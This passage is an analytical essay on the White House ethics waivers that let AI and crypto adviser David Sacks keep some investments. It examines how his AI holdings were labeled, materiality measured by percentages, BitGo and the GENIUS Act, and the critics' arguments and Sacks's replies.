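Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation, are the president and chief operating officer of Sacks's firm, Craft. Craft replied that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched, but he is not one of the directors named in the filing. An endorsement does not give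 him a financial interest under Section 208, so this connection would not by itself require a waiver.

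## Whether the remaining holdings were small enough to waive

The White House's case for letting Sacks keep his remaining investments has four premises: that the White House had correctly identified the holdings that conflicted with his work, that those holdings were a small share of his wealth, that a share that small would not sway him, and that the government needed his expertise. The second and third premises depend on the first, because if the White House left conflicting companies out of its count, the share it calculated was too low.

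### Which companies counted as AI holdings

The New York Times tested the first premise in a November 2025 investigation by comparing the label on each investment in Sacks's filings with the way the company presented itself. It counted 708 technology investments belonging to Sacks or Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver labeled 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work for the Federal Government* described the 438 as companies that pitch themselves as AI businesses or have "AI" in their names. Gizmodo listed them as if they were additional to the 449, but they are part of that total.

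By the Times's count, the White House treated about 2 percent of the AI-related holdings as AI holdings. Some of that gap comes from a loose definition of an AI company. As Gizmodo noted, nearly every technology start-up had "pivoted to AI" in the previous two years, and a company that adds a chatbot to its payroll software has a commercial reason to call itself an AI company. The Times also counted companies rather than dollars, so a $20,000 stake held through a fund adds as much to the total as a $20 million one.

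Palantir, a data-analysis company that Sacks backed early on, can accurately be labeled a software company. Founded in 2003, it sells software to armies, government agencies and businesses. But in 2023 it launched a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and it has since credited AI with much of its growth. A reviewer who relied on the software label could miss how much Palantir stands to gain from federal AI policy.

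In the AI waiver, the White House conceded that many of the software companies were likely to use AI later. The lawyers had noticed the problem and disclosed it. But they also expected the software group to become more exposed to AI policy while Sacks was making that policy, which is a reason to count those companies.

The White House could reply that it had to limit which companies counted as AI companies. If every company that uses AI counted, an adviser on AI would have to sell almost all his technology investments, and few investors would take the job. The definition it chose at least covered the companies most exposed to federal AI policy.

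The test in Section 208 is whether a particular government matter would directly and predictably affect the company, which can't be determined from the label or the Times's count. A maker of cooling equipment for data centers might never mention AI and still gain from a rule that speeds up data center permits, while a start-up with "AI" in its name might gain nothing from it. To apply the test correctly, the White House would have had to compare the holdings with the policies Sacks was likely to work on, because even a careful sorting of companies into AI, software and hardware cannot show which ones those policies would affect.

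### A small share of an unknown total

In the crypto waiver, Warrington put the private company stakes at under 3.8 percent of Sacks's investment assets, but the public does not know what those assets were worth. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, gave Sacks's estimated net worth as $2 billion. Net worth differs from investment assets because it includes houses and subtracts debts. The table therefore uses two hypothetical totals for his investment assets to show how much depends on the missing number.

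| Share of investment assets in the crypto waiver | If the total were $500 million | If the total were $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All private crypto company stakes (3.8 percent, the upper limit) | $19 million | $76 million |
| BitGo (2.468 percent) | $12.3 million | $49.4 million |
| Lightning Labs (about 1.1 percent) | $5.5 million | $22 million |
| Crypto holdings still to be sold (0.1 percent, the upper limit) | $0.5 million | $2 million |

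The same 3.8 percent could be $19 million or $76 million, depending on the missing total. Warrington presumably knew which was closer, because Sacks had to disclose his interests to get the waiver. The White House could therefore judge the conflict, but no one else can check that judgment without the total.

OGE's regulation lists both the dollar value of the interest and its share of the employee's assets. A defender of the waiver could argue that the share is the better measure, because temptation depends on how much difference the money would make to the person. That argument has some merit, since a gain of $2 million would change most people's lives but barely register for a billionaire. But if the percentage alone always decided the matter, the richest officials could keep the largest conflicts of interest.

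Sacks's hundreds of AI-related stakes could also each be small but add up to a large share of his wealth. If he had 400 stakes, each worth 0.05 percent of his assets, together they would make up 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real total could be far lower. But a policy that helps AI start-ups in general would tend to raise the value of many of these stakes at once, so the combined figure is the one that matters for industry-wide work.

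A partner's claim on a fund's profits is even harder to express as a percentage. Suppose a fund has invested $100 million and its companies are still worth $100 million. A manager entitled to 20 percent of the profits would receive nothing if the fund sold everything that day, so the claim might appear on a list of assets at little or no value. If the companies doubled in value, the claim would be worth $20 million. A manager's holdings can therefore be small by current value even if the manager stands to gain a lot from the companies' growth. Venture capital managers are paid largely through such claims.

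The White House also said that Sacks had sold or was selling "over 99 percent" of certain holdings. That could be true of the value of a narrower group, such as the holdings that the White House itself had classed as conflicts. In that case the figure depends on the disputed labels, and moving a valuable company from "software" to "AI" could lower it considerably. The figure cannot refer to his total investment assets, because the BitGo and Lightning Labs stakes that he kept came to more than 3.5 percent of those by themselves, or to the number of AI-related investments, because he and Craft kept more than 400.

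### BitGo and the stablecoin law

The third premise, that small holdings would not sway Sacks, is partly a claim about his character. Shontell found it unlikely that a man worth an estimated $2 billion had gone to Washington mainly to "grift". That seems right, but the legal standard is lower. An official can take a job for honorable reasons and still favor a policy that benefits his investments, perhaps without noticing.

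BitGo is the best test of the premise because the stake was relatively large and the policy is easy to identify. On July 18, 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Sacks had promoted. It requires issuers to back their stablecoins with reserves and allows only regulated institutions to look after those reserves. More stablecoins would probably mean more reserves for BitGo to look after.

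Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo before the company went public. Sacks shared that stake with his colleagues and the investors in Craft's funds, and his own part is undisclosed. The 2.468 percent figure in the crypto waiver measures his interest in BitGo relative to his other investments, not how much of the company he owned.

BitGo's shares began trading on January 22, 2026. The company and some of its backers raised $212.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Firm BitGo Pares Gains in Debut After $212.8 Million IPO* (2026). They sold the shares at $18, above the range they had proposed, and investors asked for about 13 times as many shares as were on sale. The price rose as high as $24.50 and closed at $18.69, which valued BitGo at $2.2 billion. At that valuation, a 7.8 percent stake would have been worth about $172 million, though Craft's percentage may have shrunk when BitGo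 issued new shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that the GENIUS Act raised the value of the BitGo stake by a fifth. If Sacks had $2 billion in investment assets, his personal gain would be about $10 million, or half a percent of those assets. Section 208 also counts the firm's gain, which would be $34 million on a Craft stake worth $170 million before the increase.

The timing suggests that the law might have helped BitGo, which announced its confidential filing for a stock listing in the same month that Trump signed it. But crypto companies were already going public. PYMNTS's *BitGo Becomes Latest Crypto Firm Planning Public Listing* reported that Circle, a stablecoin issuer, had listed in June, before the law passed. BitGo's revenue was also already growing, from $1.12 billion in the first half of 2024 to $4.19 billion in the first half of 2025, although its net income fell from $30.9 million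 to $12.6 million.

Investors may have bought Circle's shares in June partly because they expected Congress to pass the bill, so Circle could have benefited from the law even though it listed before the law took effect. Later evidence of a benefit to crypto companies is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of BitGo's debut, Bitcoin had fallen about 29 percent since early October, and newly listed crypto stocks such as Circle and Gemini had dropped with it. In the third quarter of 2026, BitGo's revenue was 51 percent lower than a year earlier. Park (2026), in *BitGo revenue falls 51% in Q3 as trading slows*, attributed the fall to weak crypto trading and to a larger share of stablecoin transactions, which carry lower margins. BitGo therefore had not clearly gained from the larger role of stablecoins in its business.

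Craft's earnings from BitGo depend on when it sold and at what price. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, listed Craft as having exited BitGo in 2026. The group published its profile on July 9, so the exit came before BitGo reported its weak third-quarter results in November. But venture firms sometimes call a stock market listing an "exit" even if they still hold shares, so Craft may not have sold everything by then.

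There is much less public evidence that the holding shaped the policy than that the policy helped the holding. Trump had campaigned in support of the crypto industry before he appointed Sacks. The GENIUS Act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with many Democrats in favor. A stablecoin law would probably have passed even if Sacks had never owned a share of BitGo. He would probably have supported it too, since people who believe in crypto tend both to invest in it and to want laws that help it.

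The waiver's critics do not have to prove otherwise, because Section 208 is preventive. Warrington had to judge the BitGo stake in March 2025, before the law passed and the company listed, so the later share price cannot show whether he was right. He could have known then that BitGo was Sacks's largest remaining crypto holding, that Congress was working on a stablecoin bill, and that the bill was likely to affect BitGo's business.

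### Chips, defense contracts and state AI laws

The AI policies that Sacks worked on are harder to connect to particular holdings. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans, which Sacks helped negotiate, for a large AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would use advanced American chips. The most obvious beneficiary was Nvidia, which designs the chips. Section 208 would have applied only if Sacks or Craft had an interest in a company that the deal affected directly. A general rise in enthusiasm for AI start-ups would be too remote an effect to count.

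Anduril, the defense contractor in Craft's portfolio, has a more direct link to Sacks's policy work. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Gizmodo said Sacks masterminded, encouraged the Pentagon to work with American AI companies. In September 2025, Anduril announced a $159 million Pentagon award to design prototype night vision equipment with AI features. An Anduril spokeswoman told the Times that the company had been talking to the Army before the plan came out, and that it won the work because its founder, Palmer Luckey, was the world's best designer of virtual reality headsets.

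Her point about timing is good. If the talks began before the plan, the plan did not start them, although it could still have made officials more willing to sign. There is also no public evidence that Sacks took part in the award. A waiver for industry-wide policy would not have covered his taking part.

Sacks's influence is clearest in the fight over state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered "onerous" to the industry. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks advocated it, according to Michigan Public, so his persistence may have mattered. The investor Marc Andreessen had called a patchwork of 50 state regimes "a startup killer". If he was right, hundreds of Craft's companies stood to gain from the order.

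The order, too, may have explanations other than Sacks's holdings. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm had lobbied for it for months, and Sacks argued in public for a single national framework. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of the order's fiercest opponents, told Michigan Public that he objected mainly to Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest. Bannon thought Sacks cared only about the technology industry's growth and ignored public safety. If Bannon was right, selling every share would not have changed Sacks's advice.

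### How far the need for expertise goes

Shontell argued for the fourth premise with a story from 2018, when Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg at a hearing how Facebook made money. Zuckerberg answered that it ran ads. She asked whether readers would rather have AI policy shaped by someone like Hatch or by an entrepreneur who had spent more than a decade around the technology. She wrote that Sacks and his friends would naturally profit if he did his job well, but that this was probably a small drawback to accept for competence.

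Sacks made a similar argument to her by phone. He said Washington was full of "Think Tank intellectuals" who had little feel for how the technology industry works or how damaging some of their ideas might be. His point about experience is reasonable, because someone who has built and funded companies will know things about hiring, pricing and product deadlines that are hard to learn from outside.

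But Sacks with his investments should be compared with Sacks without them, or with another experienced founder who was willing to sell, rather than with Hatch. Sacks would have kept the knowledge he gained in his career even if he had sold his investments. The government needed the waiver to get him to serve on his own terms, since he did not want to leave Craft. Accepting those terms may have been worthwhile, because stakes in private companies are slow to sell and talented people can refuse a job. These are reasons to recruit him, though, and they do not make his remaining holdings any smaller, which matters because need alone cannot justify a waiver under Section 208(b)(1).

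Shontell herself wanted anyone close to the president to practice "radical transparency" and avoid major conflicts. The arrangement did not meet the first condition because Sacks's total assets were undisclosed.

### The critics and Sacks's reply

After the Times investigation, Kathleen Clark, the government ethics scholar who had already criticized the crypto waiver, told Michigan Public, "These are sham ethics waivers." She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position, and she compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

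The comparison to a pardon captures the practical effect, since a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution for work that would otherwise be a crime. It is less fair as a description of the law, because Congress expressly allowed such waivers and they require disclosure and a written finding, while a pardon requires neither. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger than her claim about motive. The reliance on percentages and the narrow AI label are visible weaknesses, but nobody outside the White House can observe an intention to enrich Sacks.

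Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on Sacks to resign. In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, it cited the 449 AI-related stakes and said his status exempted him from key disclosure requirements and anti-corruption laws. The disclosure claim is largely right, but the claim about anti-corruption laws goes too far, because Section 208 applied to Sacks in full, which is why he needed waivers.

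Some of the criticism concerns ties that no waiver could address, because Section 208 does not forbid an official from favoring friends, donors or an industry he admires. In her May letter to OGE, Warren cited reports that Sacks was co-hosting a dinner that evening, at $1.5 million a head, where crypto executives would raise money for a group supporting Trump.

Sacks denied having any conflict. He hired a defamation law firm, which sent letters to the Times while its reporters were still working, and he accused the newspaper of having "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts". The Times stood by its reporting. Shontell reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Elon Musk all defended him. Benioff said he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary", which praised his ability but did not address the size of his holdings.

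On his podcast, Sacks said that OGE had approved the waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts among Craft's investments. OGE had commented on drafts, but the White House decided whether to grant the waivers. The claim that he had no conflicts is also hard to reconcile with the waivers. An official needs a waiver only if he has an interest that would otherwise disqualify him, so by granting two, the White House accepted that conflicts existed and judged them small enough to tolerate.

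Sacks also replied that taking the job had substantially reduced his net worth, because he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of positions in promising companies. This may well be true. A sale at a fair price does not by itself make the seller poorer, but Sacks could not defer the tax, may have had to accept low prices for fund interests, and gave up any later gains. xAI, for example, was worth far more at the start of 2026 than a year earlier. Bitcoin, however, fell from above $100,000 just before the inauguration, by which time Sacks had sold his, to about $89,000 when BitGo listed a year later.

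Even a large loss on the assets Sacks sold would not show that he had nothing to gain from the ones he kept. An official who gives up $100 million to take a job can still earn $10 million from a rule he writes. The loss is good evidence that he did not take the job to get rich, but Section 208 concerns the $10 million he could gain from the rule.
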